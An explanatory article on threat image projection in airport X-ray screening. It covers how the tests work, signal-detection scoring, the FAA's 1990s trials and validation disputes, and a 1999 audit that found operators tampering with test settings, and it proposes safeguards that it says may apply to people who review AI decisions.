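# Threat image projection: how airport baggage screeners are tested on the job, and what this offers for checking people who review AI decisions

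## How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) is software in airport X-ray machines that shows baggage screeners stored images of guns, knives and bombs during their ordinary work and records whether they notice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airport security, was planning a trial of it in 1995. Many countries now require it, as Riz à Porta and colleagues note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Airports use it to train and score screeners. It helps them tell whether a screener would catch a serious error when such errors almost never come up, a problem that also arises when people check the decisions of AI systems.

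### The screener's task

At a checkpoint lane, one screener at a time watches a monitor showing X-ray images of the bags on a conveyor belt. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995), written for the FAA, describes the work. The screener studies the size, outline, angle and shape of the bag's contents, and can magnify part of the image or switch between colour and black and white. If everything is recognisable and harmless, the bag moves on. If something is not recognisable, the screener can reposition the bag and scan it again, and if the item is still unclear, a colleague opens the bag. If there is an obvious weapon, the belt stops and the bag stays in the machine while the screener presses an emergency button, alerts the supervisor and waits for the police.

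Most of these decisions take seconds. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Zurich research centre, describes a simulated cabin-baggage task in which screeners had 12 seconds per image. European rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes at the screen at a time, and they must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images.

Real bombs are very rare at checkpoints, and Fobes and McAnulty described screeners going weeks, months or years without seeing an actual threat. This makes the job hard to learn from, because screeners usually find out about only one kind of mistake. When a screener stops a harmless bag, a colleague searches it, finds nothing, and the screener learns of the mistake within minutes. But if a screener passes a dangerous bag, the passenger leaves with it, and normally nobody at the checkpoint ever finds out. A screener who has missed nothing can therefore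 have the same record after ten years as one who would miss half of all bombs.

### One test, from log-in to record

A US patent, *Threat image projection system*, filed in 1998 and granted in 2005, describes the whole procedure, and later accounts of working systems broadly match it.

The screener first logs in with an identification number and a passcode, so that the software can score each individual rather than only a machine or a shift. In the patent's design, the screener's name then appears on the monitor so that a supervisor can check that the right person is logged in. The European Commission (2023), in the consolidated text of its Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, requires a unique identifier for anyone using a machine with TIP.

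The software schedules tests by the number of bags screened rather than by time, so a screener sees roughly the same proportion of tests in a quiet hour as in a busy one. An authorised manager sets how often tests appear, how irregularly they are spaced, and what share of them comes from each category of threat. The usual rate is 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

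When a test is due, the software draws an image at random from the TIP library, its collection of stored threat images. The European airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Every object appeared from four angles, so each library held only about 250 different objects.

At a checkpoint, the stored image is a fictional threat item (FTI), a picture of a single object. The software merges it into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag at a random position. In the patent, the software also checks that the object fits, because a weapon larger than the bag would reveal the test. If the object does not fit, the software abandons the attempt and tells the screener, who may have seen part of it. Otherwise the screener gets no warning, and the European regulation forbids any sign that a test is coming or under way until the feedback message appears.

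The screener now has a limited time to respond; the patent suggests six seconds. If they spot something suspicious, they press the same button whether the threat is real or projected, so they don't have to decide whether it is a test before acting.

What follows depends on what was in the image:

- If the screener presses the button and an FTI was present, a message confirms the find. The American version flashed its congratulations, according to Route Fifty (2001), a news outlet for state and local government.
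- If the time runs out on an FTI, a message reports the miss. In the FAA's system the belt also stopped and the software directed the screener to search the bag, as Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported.
- If the screener presses the button and there was no FTI, the system logs a non-TIP alarm. Staff then have to treat the find as possibly real, and search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.

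The European regulation requires a message in each of these cases, and also when a projection fails visibly. The message must not cover the bag's image, and it stays on the screen until the screener clears it. No message appears when the screener passes a bag that contained no test image, even if the bag held a real bomb. Screeners therefore learn when they miss a test image, but TIP still gives them no feedback when they miss a real threat.

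Finally, the software records each response under the screener's name. The European regulation requires it to keep individual results for at least 12 months in a form that managers can turn into reports. Memory was scarcer in the 1990s, and the patent's machine could hold three months of data. It stopped scanning bags if 90 days passed without a download.

### The second look

After a hit, the FTI disappears and the screener has to inspect the same bag again. Buser and colleagues mention this step in passing, as part of the routine at the airport they studied, but it deserves more attention.

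The bag belongs to a real passenger, and the screener has not finished looking at it. After finding what seemed to be a gun, most people would stop searching and press the button, as the procedure requires. The screener then learns that the gun was a projection from a message that covers only the projected object. The screener can easily feel that the alarm has been explained and the bag is fine, even though some of the passenger's belongings may not have been examined yet and the FTI may have overlapped others.

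A screener who clears the bag after a hit without looking at it again has inspected it less thoroughly than if there had been no test. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, FTIs appeared on 2.9% of bags. At that rate, skipping the second look would regularly leave bags half-inspected, and the best screeners would leave the most, because they score the most hits. The FAA's instruction to search the bag after a miss addresses the same problem for images the screener fails to spot. Rapiscan Systems, a manufacturer, lets managers set both an initial and a secondary decision time on its machines, and the secondary one probably governs this re-inspection.

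Any test that alters a live case instead of adding an artificial one would create the same hazard. Whoever runs the test has to make sure the live case still gets a full examination afterwards.

### Test objects and test bags

The alternative to an FTI is a combined threat image (CTI), a stored X-ray image of a whole bag with a threat already in it. The system shows the CTI between images of real bags. Because it doesn't contain a passenger's bag, the screener has nothing to look at a second time.

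CTIs suit hold baggage, the suitcases that passengers check in. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that in many hold-baggage systems the operators work apart from the passengers and see the bags only as images, so they cannot tell an extra image from the rest. Cabin-baggage screeners can see the passengers and their luggage, and would notice a bag on the monitor that was not on the belt. Hofer and Schwaninger consider CTIs impossible in that setting. The FAA's early designers evidently thought them possible, since the system that Route Fifty described in 2000 could insert a "ghost" bag among real ones at the checkpoint.

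European law allows an airport to use CTIs only where the screener cannot see the bags going into the machine and cannot work out that a CTI is, or might be, on the screen. Some cabin-baggage screeners now work remotely, so under this wording they could receive CTIs too. The regulation also requires the library to be large enough to make it reasonably certain that no screener sees the same CTI twice within 12 months. A whole bag, with its particular shoes and chargers, is presumably easier to remember than a single object that appears in a different bag each time.

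CTIs make the better test where they are possible. Experts can review each one in advance and remove any that are too easy, too hard or implausible. Screeners who receive the same CTI also face the same difficulty, because the threat is in the same place in the same bag. The difficulty of an FTI depends on which passenger's bag is in the machine and where in the bag the object appears. FTIs also do not always look real. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged about a third of the images to be unrealistic in some way. A whole-bag library can also include harmless bags, which makes possible a measurement that FTIs cannot provide.

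### What the hit rate leaves out

Any decision about a bag has one of four outcomes.

| | Screener raises the alarm | Screener passes the bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat in the bag** | Hit | Miss |
| **No threat in the bag** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of threats that the screener reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener reports as threats. The two rates rise and fall together. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) point out in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* that someone who called every bag dangerous would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. A high hit rate can therefore come from skill at spotting threats or from a readiness to report bags.

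Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists apply to tasks like this one, separates the two. It assumes that each image leaves the screener with some amount of evidence for a threat, which one can picture as a point on a line. Harmless bags produce a bell-shaped spread of points. Bags with threats produce a second spread further to the right, and the two overlap, because some harmless bags look suspicious and some threats look ordinary. The screener raises the alarm whenever the evidence passes a certain point on the line, the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

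d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842, z(20%) is −0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645. The position of the criterion comes from the same two numbers:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

When c is zero, the criterion lies midway between the two curves. A positive c means the screener needs a lot of evidence before stopping a bag, and a negative c means the screener stops bags readily.

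Suppose two screeners both detect 80% of threats. The first sends 5% of harmless bags for a search (a false alarm), and the second sends 20%. The first screener's d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and their c is about 0.40. The second screener's d′ is 0.842 + 0.842, or about 1.68, and their c is 0. The first is clearly better at telling threats from harmless bags, but a report that listed only hit rates would show them as equal.

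If the second screener were as cautious as the first, with d′ still at 1.68 but c at 0.40, the hit rate would be about 67% and the false alarm rate about 11%. The second screener's actual hit rate was 13 percentage points higher because they were readier to press the button.

Sterchi and colleagues add a warning about d′ itself. The formula assumes that the two curves are equally wide, and in baggage screening they seem not to be, possibly because threats vary so much in difficulty. When the researchers instructed 31 professional screeners to raise the alarm more readily, d′ fell, though a sound measure of ability should have stayed put. A related measure, dₐ, allows for the unequal widths through a slope s, the ratio of the spread for harmless bags to the spread for bags with threats:

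dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

With s set to 0.6, dₐ remained stable under the same instruction. The slope was 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 screeners, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting dₐ with that value alongside d′. For the two screeners above, dₐ is about 2.10 and 1.60. The gap narrows from 0.80 to 0.51 but the order stays the same, so the correction matters more for comparing people with very different habits than for the basic point about hit rates.

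Hofer and Schwaninger give two reasons why a checkpoint cannot calculate either measure properly from its TIP records. First, a non-TIP alarm may be a real find, which should count in the screener's favour, rather than a false alarm. Second, the cabin-baggage reports they used did not log correct rejections, so the number of harmless bags a screener passed has to be estimated from the average ratio of tests to bags. Rapiscan's management reports nonetheless equate the false alarm rate with non-TIP events. As a simple fix, Hofer and Schwaninger propose recording real finds separately, adding them to the hits and subtracting them from the non-TIP alarms. Hold-baggage systems that mix harmless CTIs with dangerous ones avoid the problem because the software has a record of what each stored bag contains.

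Many of these false alarms follow correct procedure, because a screener who cannot identify an object is supposed to ask for a bag search. The false alarm rate is needed to interpret the hit rate, but it is not a count of screeners' mistakes.

### Practice, alertness and measurement

Airports run TIP for three purposes, the first of which is practice. Screeners who would otherwise never see a bomb on the monitor see many, in ordinary bags and under normal time pressure, and they learn immediately which ones they missed.

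The second purpose is to keep screeners alert. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and Fobes and McAnulty expected that with regular test images, screeners would keep looking as if a threat might be there. Recent laboratory work gives this some support. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that students searching for a rare letter caught it more often when test trials were mixed into the task.

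The third is measurement. At many airports under European rules, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must take remedial training and pass an image-interpretation test before returning to the monitor. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their hit rates. A screener worried about their hit rate can raise it by stopping more bags.

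These purposes partly conflict. Feedback makes TIP useful as practice, but it also teaches screeners what is in the library, and an image they have learned to recognise is a poorer test of whether they would find something new. And if frequent test images do keep screeners alert, a TIP score does not show how well they would do without TIP.

The older way to measure a checkpoint's performance is the covert test, in which a person is instructed to try to take a real or simulated prohibited item through security. The 1998 patent describes two drawbacks. Screeners come to recognise a regular tester and pay closer attention when that person appears, and hiring enough different testers to measure each screener's performance is expensive. Over four years, the airport studied by Buser and colleagues recorded roughly 1,650 TIP events per screener, while the screeners with covert test results had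 about two and a half tests each. But a covert test uses a physical object in a physical bag, so there is no doubt about whether software placed the object convincingly. This makes covert tests the natural way to check whether the screeners who catch the most projected images also catch the most real objects.

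## The US aviation regulator's first trials, 1995 to 2000

The idea of mixing artificial targets with real ones is older than airport screening. Radar operators and factory inspectors, like baggage screeners, watch for something that hardly ever appears. In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent described a common suggestion for making those operators and inspectors more efficient: "the insertion of artificial signals interspersed amongst the real ones". Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle of TIP to this passage.

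Psychologists call the decline in performance over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Fobes and McAnulty, who planned the FAA's trial, attributed much of it to expectation. People who rarely see a target come to expect fewer, so they demand more evidence before reporting one and miss more of them. The misses then make targets seem even rarer. Artificial signals should break this cycle, provided people learn immediately which ones they caught. But most of the research involved watches of an hour or more, and American checkpoint screeners changed positions after 20 to 30 minutes. Fobes and McAnulty expected the effect to build up over many shifts, but cited no study showing that it did.

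The FAA took up the idea after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. In response, Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, which required the agency to improve human performance in airport security as well as the equipment. The FAA's budget for security research rose from $9.9 million in 1989 to $35.9 million in 1994, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1994). In June 1991 the agency set up a research programme on the people who operate the equipment (Fobes, McAnulty and Klock, 1995, *Aviation Security Human Factors Test and Evaluation Master Plan for the Airport Demonstration*).

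That programme produced the Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS). Its two parts were computer-based training away from the checkpoint and TIP.

### The plan for Los Angeles

The FAA advertised for manufacturers, but only EG&G Astrophysics agreed to let the agency evaluate its TIP device. The agency planned to connect the device to two of the three X-ray machines at Terminal 2 of Los Angeles International Airport, where 24 screeners would work with TIP. Another 30 screeners, in Terminal 7, would work without it as a control group. Fobes and McAnulty expected some to quit and hoped to finish with 20 in each group, a reasonable precaution given how often screeners left. *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put annual screener turnover at that airport at 88% in 1998–99 and the average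 across 19 large airports at 126%.

Fobes and McAnulty kept the groups in separate terminals because screeners in the control group who saw others getting special treatment might become discouraged and perform worse. But the groups could then differ in ways unrelated to TIP, such as their employer's training or the kind of luggage they saw. To reduce this problem, the researchers planned to match the groups on two puzzle tests of the ability to find hidden shapes and patterns.

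Everyone would first take a bomb-detection test. The Terminal 2 group would then work with TIP for four weeks, seeing between 2 and 24 FTIs per shift, and both groups would take the test again. After the Terminal 2 group had worked with TIP for about eight more weeks, both groups would take a final test. The control group's results would show how much people improve just by repeating the test.

The test took about 35 minutes and consisted of 200 X-ray images on a computer, 25 with a simulated bomb and 175 harmless. The researchers used stored images because repeated trials with real bags would have held up passengers. Fobes and McAnulty accepted that the test would measure screeners at their best, since they would know to expect simulated bombs and one image in eight had one. It could show whether TIP had taught them to recognise bombs, but not whether TIP made them more likely to notice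 a real one during normal work.

After each yes or no, the screener also had to say how sure they were. This gives a better estimate of d′ than a single pair of hit and false alarm rates. Suppose a screener gives the 25 bomb images 12 confident yeses, 5 doubtful yeses, 4 doubtful noes and 4 confident noes. For the 175 harmless images, the numbers are 7, 14, 28 and 126. The researcher can then calculate the two rates three times, each time with a looser definition of an alarm:

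| What counts as an alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident yes | 48% | 4% | −0.05 | −1.75 |
| Any yes | 68% | 12% | 0.47 | −1.17 |
| Anything except a confident no | 84% | 28% | 0.99 | −0.58 |

A straight line fits the three pairs of z-values closely:

z(hit rate) = 1.52 + 0.89 × z(false alarm rate)

The researcher reads d′ at the point on this line where the response criterion c is zero, so the two z-values are equal and opposite. Here they are 0.80 and −0.80, so d′ is 1.60. The line has a slope of 1 if the spreads for harmless and dangerous bags are equally wide, so the Los Angeles test could have revealed the problem with d′ that Sterchi and colleagues described in 2019.

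### What would count as success

Fobes and McAnulty set three conditions for judging that TIP worked as training. The TIP group's detection rate and d′ both had to rise and stay up, and its false alarm rate could not rise.

The last two conditions matter because, in theory, test images work by making screeners expect threats. If they do, screeners will press the button more readily, and both hits and false alarms will rise. TIP could then have the effect that the vigilance research predicted and still fail the FAA's test, unless practice also made screeners better at telling bombs from harmless objects.

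With so few screeners, though, the condition on false alarms was easy to meet. TIP would pass unless the trained group's false alarm rate was statistically significantly higher than the control group's. If individual screeners' rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two groups of 20 would have to differ by more than 6 points for the difference to be significant on a standard test. An increase of 5 points would probably have passed, even though screeners would have stopped another 50 of every 1,000 harmless bags.

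The FAA also wanted to know whether TIP kept screeners alert at the checkpoint, so it planned to track the Terminal 2 group's weekly hit rate on FTIs. The rate was supposed to rise during the first four weeks and not fall during the next eight.

This was much weaker evidence than the computer test could provide. Fobes and McAnulty wrote that the device recorded neither false alarms nor the total number of bags, so they could not calculate d′ from its data. A rising hit rate might only have meant that screeners pressed the button more often. Elsewhere, the plan describes the device as recording false alarms, but its list of data to collect from the checkpoint includes only hits and misses. There was also no comparison group, because the controls would not see FTIs at the checkpoint.

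Screeners might also have come to recognise the images. The FAA required a library of at least 300 FTIs. At 12 per shift and five shifts a week, a screener would see 720 in 12 weeks, so many images would have to repeat. The computer test used separate images, so it was a better check on whether screeners had learned anything that applied beyond those images in the library.

The trial was due to run from 31 July to 10 November 1995, with a report of the results in January 1996. It is unclear whether it ran as planned, because the published plan is dated December 1995 and still describes the trial in the future tense. A search of public sources found neither the planned report nor the text of an earlier FAA report on the same device, Nadler, Mengert and Carpenter-Smith's *Airport Security Screener Performance Gains Due to On-Line Training and Testing* (1994), whose title suggests a favourable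 result. The public evidence from these first trials therefore includes a fairly careful design but no data.

### A rule that depended on TIP

In 1996, airlines were responsible for checkpoints and usually hired private companies to run them. After TWA Flight 800 crashed that July, Congress told the FAA to certify these companies and to set performance standards for screening. The FAA now needed a uniform way to measure performance and chose TIP, which gave the system a second purpose.

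The FAA's existing covert tests were a poor measure of screeners' performance. GAO found that the combined detection rate for test objects in carry-on bags rose between the 1998 and 1999 fiscal years, even though the rate for each of the two kinds of object fell. The combined rate rose because inspectors used a larger share of the easier kind in the second year. A TIP hit rate can mislead in the same way if the mix of images changes, but with TIP a regulator can give every airport the same mix.

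In May 1998 the FAA withdrew its first notice about the planned rule. In *Certification of Screening Companies* (1998), it said it would delay work on the rule until it had validated TIP, and that it expected validation to take another six to eight months. The FAA also intended to use TIP scores to check whether its new hiring tests and computer-based training improved performance on the job. If TIP scores were a poor measure of screeners, the agency would also misjudge the companies, the hiring tests and the training.

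Meanwhile the equipment was giving trouble. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) later listed the faults of early versions:

- Some showed images at set time intervals, so screeners could work out when the next one was due.
- Some projected images when there was no bag in the machine.
- Some projected objects that were larger than the bag.

Each of these faults makes a test image easier to identify as a test, so a screener's hit rate can rise without the screener getting better at finding weapons. The faults also undermine the argument about alertness, because a screener who knows when to expect a test image has little reason to look harder the rest of the time. According to the same office, technical improvements had largely removed these faults by 2002.

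Other problems delayed the validation. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1999) reported that one manufacturer had been slow to get its equipment working, and that the software did not have enough unique identification numbers for all the screeners. The FAA then corrected the shortage of numbers, which was a serious fault in a system meant to score individuals. The agency had planned to add TIP to 284 existing X-ray machines at 19 large airports from April 1998, but hardware and software problems led it to buy new machines instead. By March 2000 it had 30 of them, at six airports.

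The FAA was also using TIP to test the people who operate explosives detection machines, but *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) found that the agency had given too little guidance on the settings. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a new federal agency, had taken over airport screening by November 2002, when its *Security of Checked Baggage on Flights Within the United States* (2002) reported that the certification rule was still only a proposal.

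### Projected and real weapons in Reno

A trial like the one planned for Los Angeles can show whether TIP improves screeners' performance, but not whether screeners who score well on TIP are also good at detecting real objects. In November 1998 and January 1999 the FAA compared TIP scores with the results of covert tests at the airport in Reno, Nevada. The covert testing unit, known as the Red Team, took physical test objects through the checkpoint. The study compared the results for the five screeners with the best TIP scores and the five with the worst.

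Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the Red Team, later made a whistleblower complaint about the study. He said one of the screeners with the worst TIP scores had done exceptionally well with physical objects. According to Dzakovic, Anthony Fainberg, the FAA official in charge of the study, told him to leave her out of the results. Dzakovic suspected that Fainberg wanted to make TIP look more effective than it was. Fainberg directed the FAA's security policy office and had signed the notice that delayed the certification rule until TIP was validated.

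Fainberg denied excluding anyone. The Red Team's leader in Reno, David Hobbs, said that to his knowledge the study had left nobody out. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in August 2002 that it had found no evidence to support the allegation.

Fainberg also argued that he had no motive, since a single unusual screener would not have changed the conclusion appreciably. This is doubtful, because in a study of ten people, dropping one could have made a weak result look strong. The investigators published no scores, but suppose that the screener in question came first with physical objects and the five best TIP scorers took the next five places. If TIP scores had nothing to do with skill, chance would still produce a ranking at least that favourable to TIP about 7.5% of the time, which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% standard. Without her, the five best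 TIP scorers would rank above all four of the others, which chance would produce only 0.8% of the time.

Her result would not have shown that TIP was useless, either. Some screeners get the worst scores partly through bad luck, and some of them will do better on any later test. Dzakovic told the investigators that, if TIP worked, the five best TIP scorers should also be the five best at finding physical objects. Hardly any practical test could meet that standard, particularly if each screener faces only a few covert tests.

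The investigators did find weaknesses in the method. Nobody had independently recorded TIP scores at the time of the covert tests. Fainberg had used scores the airport's screening company had collected well beforehand, so a screener's skill could have changed in between. Comparing only the best and worst scorers also probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is among screeners in general, because most score in the middle. Whether or not the allegation was true, the Reno study could not have settled whether TIP scores were valid. Eric Neiderman, an FAA psychologist, told the investigators that the study was not definitive and had only ever been a basic assessment.

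### The FAA's validation claims

In February 1999, FAA officials told GAO that they had analysed the available TIP data in January and validated TIP as an effective and reliable way to measure screeners' performance. GAO repeated this in its report, calling the system an accurate measurement, but did not describe the data or the analysis.

The FAA announced that TIP scores were reliable and valid before it had most of the evidence that could have supported this. To show that the scores were reliable, it needed to find that the same screeners scored similarly in different periods. Showing that they were valid required a comparison with real objects, and the only one on the public record from that time is Reno. GAO noted that TIP was still in research and development. The FAA's researchers were running a longer evaluation, due to finish in mid-1999, and the agency still had to collect larger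 samples before it could set performance standards.

Monichetti and Snyder (2000) then proposed a better test in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection*, comparing screeners' performance on real threat items, FTIs and CTIs. In a laboratory the researchers know what every bag contains, so they could count false alarms and correct rejections as well as hits and misses. The comparison would show directly whether screeners found FTIs much easier or harder than real objects. But similar averages would not prove that the same screeners do well on both, which a regulator needs to know before using TIP to judge individuals.

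The results of this study do not appear to be public. Since 1997 the FAA had treated the results of its covert tests as sensitive security information, and it may have withheld these for the same reason. The inspector general's office wrote that an FAA evaluation in 2000, presumably this one, had shown TIP to be useful as an additional tool for measuring how well screeners detected threats. That conclusion is more modest than the FAA's claim of January 1999, and the office added that the images needed to be more realistic and that TIP could not replace covert tests that used physical objects. The FAA planned to start buying another 1,380 TIP-equipped machines in the middle of 2000, the same year as the laboratory study.

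## The 1999 audit that found operators changing the test settings

By 1999 the FAA was also running TIP on the CTX 5500, a machine that scans checked suitcases for explosives. When the machine raises an alarm, an operator studies the image and either clears the bag or sends it for a search. InVision Technologies, the manufacturer, supplied a TIP library of 1,600 CTIs (images of whole bags with bombs in them), which was due to grow to 2,400.

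In 1999, the Department of Transportation's inspector general was auditing the use of this equipment. The auditors thought the problems with TIP were too urgent to wait for the full audit, due that December, so in October they published an interim report, *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (Stefani, 1999). It described operators who had obtained restricted passwords and were using them to change the test or turn it off.

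### Who stood to gain from a high score

The FAA's planned certification rule depended on TIP scores. According to an FAA news release (2000), a company whose screeners fell short would lose its certification and could no longer work at airports. The FAA also expected companies to retrain screeners who missed particular items, and to move those who did badly in general to other duties, such as operating hand-held metal detectors.

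None of this was in force when the auditors visited, so no company could yet lose its certification over a TIP score. Stefani does not say why operators tampered with the settings. Some may have wanted better scores, but those who turned TIP off got no score at all and may have found the tests a nuisance. Operators interfered this much before the scores had serious consequences, so the FAA had reason to expect more interference afterwards.

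### What the auditors found

Between April and June 1999, the auditors visited seven airports: Honolulu, Los Angeles, Portland, San Francisco, Seattle-Tacoma and the two main airports serving Washington, DC. They interviewed airline and screening company staff, FAA agents and the manufacturer's engineers, looked at the machines' settings and watched operators respond to test images. They later added Miami, Chicago O'Hare and the three large airports around New York. Each of the first seven airports had at least one of three problems.

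The first was that the FAA had told airlines to "turn TIP on" without giving them further instructions. They knew about the system only from InVision's service engineer and a short section of the operator's guide. Some airlines and screening companies ran TIP as they thought best, while others ignored it and waited for guidance.

At two airports, operators had learned passwords meant only for supervisors and managers. Airline and screening company representatives believed that the manufacturer's technicians had given out the passwords. At one of these airports, operators had entered the TIP program several times to switch it off or change how often tests appeared. The auditors alerted the FAA's security manager there, and someone was supposed to change the password. When the auditors checked again, nobody had changed it, and TIP was off on one machine. They alerted the manager again, but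 operators kept manipulating the program.

The third problem was that the FAA had not told anyone what settings to use. InVision's engineer or a manager at the screening company chose them. According to the FAA, the typical rate was one test image per 100 passengers' bags, plus or minus 25. At three airports the auditors found much higher rates, including a busy machine that showed a test image every 8 bags, plus or minus 2.

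A high test rate can have an innocent explanation. In the last quarter of 1999 the average CTX machine scanned only 239 bags a day, according to figures Stefani gave a House subcommittee in March 2000. At one test per 100 bags, all the machine's operators together would get two or three tests a day, so a manager who wanted to score individuals quickly might well raise the rate. This explanation is less convincing for a busy machine, which would produce plenty of tests at a lower rate.

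### How a predictable test stops measuring anything

In the clearest case of tampering, a machine had originally been set to show one test image per 50 bags, with a random variation of plus or minus 100 bags. Operators changed this to one per 3 bags with no variation, so a test image appeared after every third passenger bag.

An operator could then get a perfect score by counting, without recognising a bomb or even looking at the passengers' bags. They would clear three bags, report the next image as a threat, and start again. The feedback message after each hit would confirm that the count was right, and a colleague taking over mid-shift could start counting from the next test.

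Calculating d′ would not have exposed this. An operator who counts would miss every real bomb but still have a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero on the test, which amounts to perfect sensitivity.

The fixed schedule also defeats TIP's purpose of keeping operators alert, because operators know which bags belong to passengers and have learned that those bags almost never contain a bomb.

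Varying the gap between tests a little helps less than one might expect. Even if the software draws each gap at random from the permitted range, an operator who has just seen a test knows that no other can appear until the shortest permitted gap has passed.

| Setting | Passengers' bags between tests | Share of passengers' bags that come before the next test is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50, ±100 | 0 to 150 | None |
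| 1 in 100, ±25 | 75 to 125 | 75% |
| 1 in 8, ±2 | 6 to 10 | 75% |
| 1 in 3, ±0 | 3 | 100% |

(The first row assumes that the software treats a negative gap as zero, since the variation is larger than the interval.)

On the machine set to 1 in 8, an operator could ignore the first six images after each test without risking their score. The seventh image had a one in five chance of being a test. Each time an image was not a test, the chance for the next one rose, first to one in four, then one in three, then one in two, until a test was certain. An operator who paid attention only from the seventh image until the next test would look at a third of the images and see every test, but leave three-quarters of the passengers' bags unexamined.

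Stefani criticised the rate on this machine because frequent tests make a pattern easier to notice, which is true, but the FAA's typical setting let operators ignore the same share of bags without missing a test. That setting was harder to exploit, because counting to 75 is tedious and operators take over from one another. Even without counting, though, an operator who has just seen a test knows that another is unlikely for a while. Of the settings in the audit, only the one that operators replaced left no such period.

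### The FAA's denial

The auditors sent the FAA a draft in August 1999, and the agency replied on 14 September. It said its own security agents could reset the test rates, but airline and screening company staff could not with the passwords assigned to their organisations. The machine had four password levels, and theirs were too low to change the rates.

This may have described the design accurately, but it did not address the finding that people were using passwords nobody had assigned to them. The FAA's other commitments suggest that it knew the passwords were not secure. It agreed to introduce access controls, and it said it would load no more test images until it was convinced that InVision had changed every password, revised its maintenance procedures and modified the software to protect the passwords better.

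Two days after the reply, the auditors returned to one of the first seven airports and met an airline employee who could change how often tests appeared on a CTX 5500, and had already done so. By then they had found unauthorised access to the settings at three of the first seven airports and at two of the five they added later. Stefani does not present these twelve airports as a random sample, so the proportion may not hold nationally, but the problem was not confined to one badly run checkpoint.

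### Why the FAA could not use the scores

Stefani recommended that the FAA issue procedures and access controls by 30 November 1999 and not rely on any TIP data until both had been working "for a sufficient period". The FAA agreed. Seven months earlier, it had told GAO that TIP was an effective and reliable measure.

New controls could not make the old scores usable, because interpreting a hit rate from the summer of 1999 would require knowing the settings at the time and whether the operator knew them. The FAA therefore had to start collecting again, which would be slow. At 239 bags a day and one test per 100 bags, a machine produces about 70 tests a month. If ten operators shared it, each would need about seven months to reach 50 tests. Even then, an operator whose true detection rate is 80% could score anywhere from about 70% to 90% by chance.

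Stefani also warned that any comparison between airports would be misleading until the FAA had identified the distorted results and allowed for them. Suppose that operators at each of ten airports detect 70% of test images, but tampering at three of the airports raises their recorded rate to 95%. The average recorded rate is then 77.5%. If the FAA set its standard at that average, it would penalise the seven companies that had left the test alone and certify the three with inflated results.

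The FAA also couldn't discard the highest scores, since some operators really are good. The companies with the weakest operators would have the most to gain from tampering, so scores might be most inflated where the FAA most needed to know about poor performance. Stefani told the House subcommittee that CTX operators had failed a significant number of the FAA's recent tests, mainly because they cleared the test bag without a search after the machine had raised an alarm.

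Different settings would have made the comparison between airports unreliable even if nobody had cheated. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, and an operator sees a bomb in one image out of nine at one test per 8 bags, but only one out of 101 at one test per 100. An airport with the higher rate could report better scores from equally skilled operators.

### Keeping the test away from the people it tests

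Better password security would have kept operators out of the settings, but a screening company could still have made its own test easier. The passwords were meant for supervisors and managers, some of whom worked for the companies that the FAA planned to judge by the scores. The FAA had already accepted a similar arrangement for the results. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that, in the Reno study, the FAA used TIP scores that the screening company had collected. Someone who gains nothing from a high score should control both the settings and the records. That rules out the operators, their supervisors and their employer, and probably the manufacturer's technicians, who have to stay on good terms with the people using the machines.

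The second safeguard is a log of every change, with the time, the old and new settings, and the person responsible. A shared password can't identify that person. If the software stores the log with the scores, an analyst can exclude only the results from periods when the settings were wrong. The number of recorded tests is also useful. A machine that scans 240 bags a day at one test per 100 bags should record about 17 tests a week. At one test per 3 bags it would record 560, and with TIP switched off it would record none. The FAA could have spotted either kind of tampering from these totals without visiting the airport, provided it also knew how many bags the machine had scanned. Missing records became a problem again in the later national programme.

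To make the timing unpredictable, the software can give every bag the same small chance of being followed by a test, however recently the last one appeared. Operators then can't predict the next test by counting bags, but the gaps between tests become very uneven. With a chance of 1 in 100, about one gap in twenty would be longer than 300 bags, and some operators would collect scores more slowly than others. This unevenness seems acceptable if it keeps people from anticipating the tests.

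The rate needs to be the same everywhere, so the regulator has to set it. This removes companies' temptation to change it, but a regulator can also want good results. GAO found that the FAA had reported progress in its covert testing after increasing the share of easier tests. The log should therefore also record changes made at headquarters, so that an outside auditor can see them.

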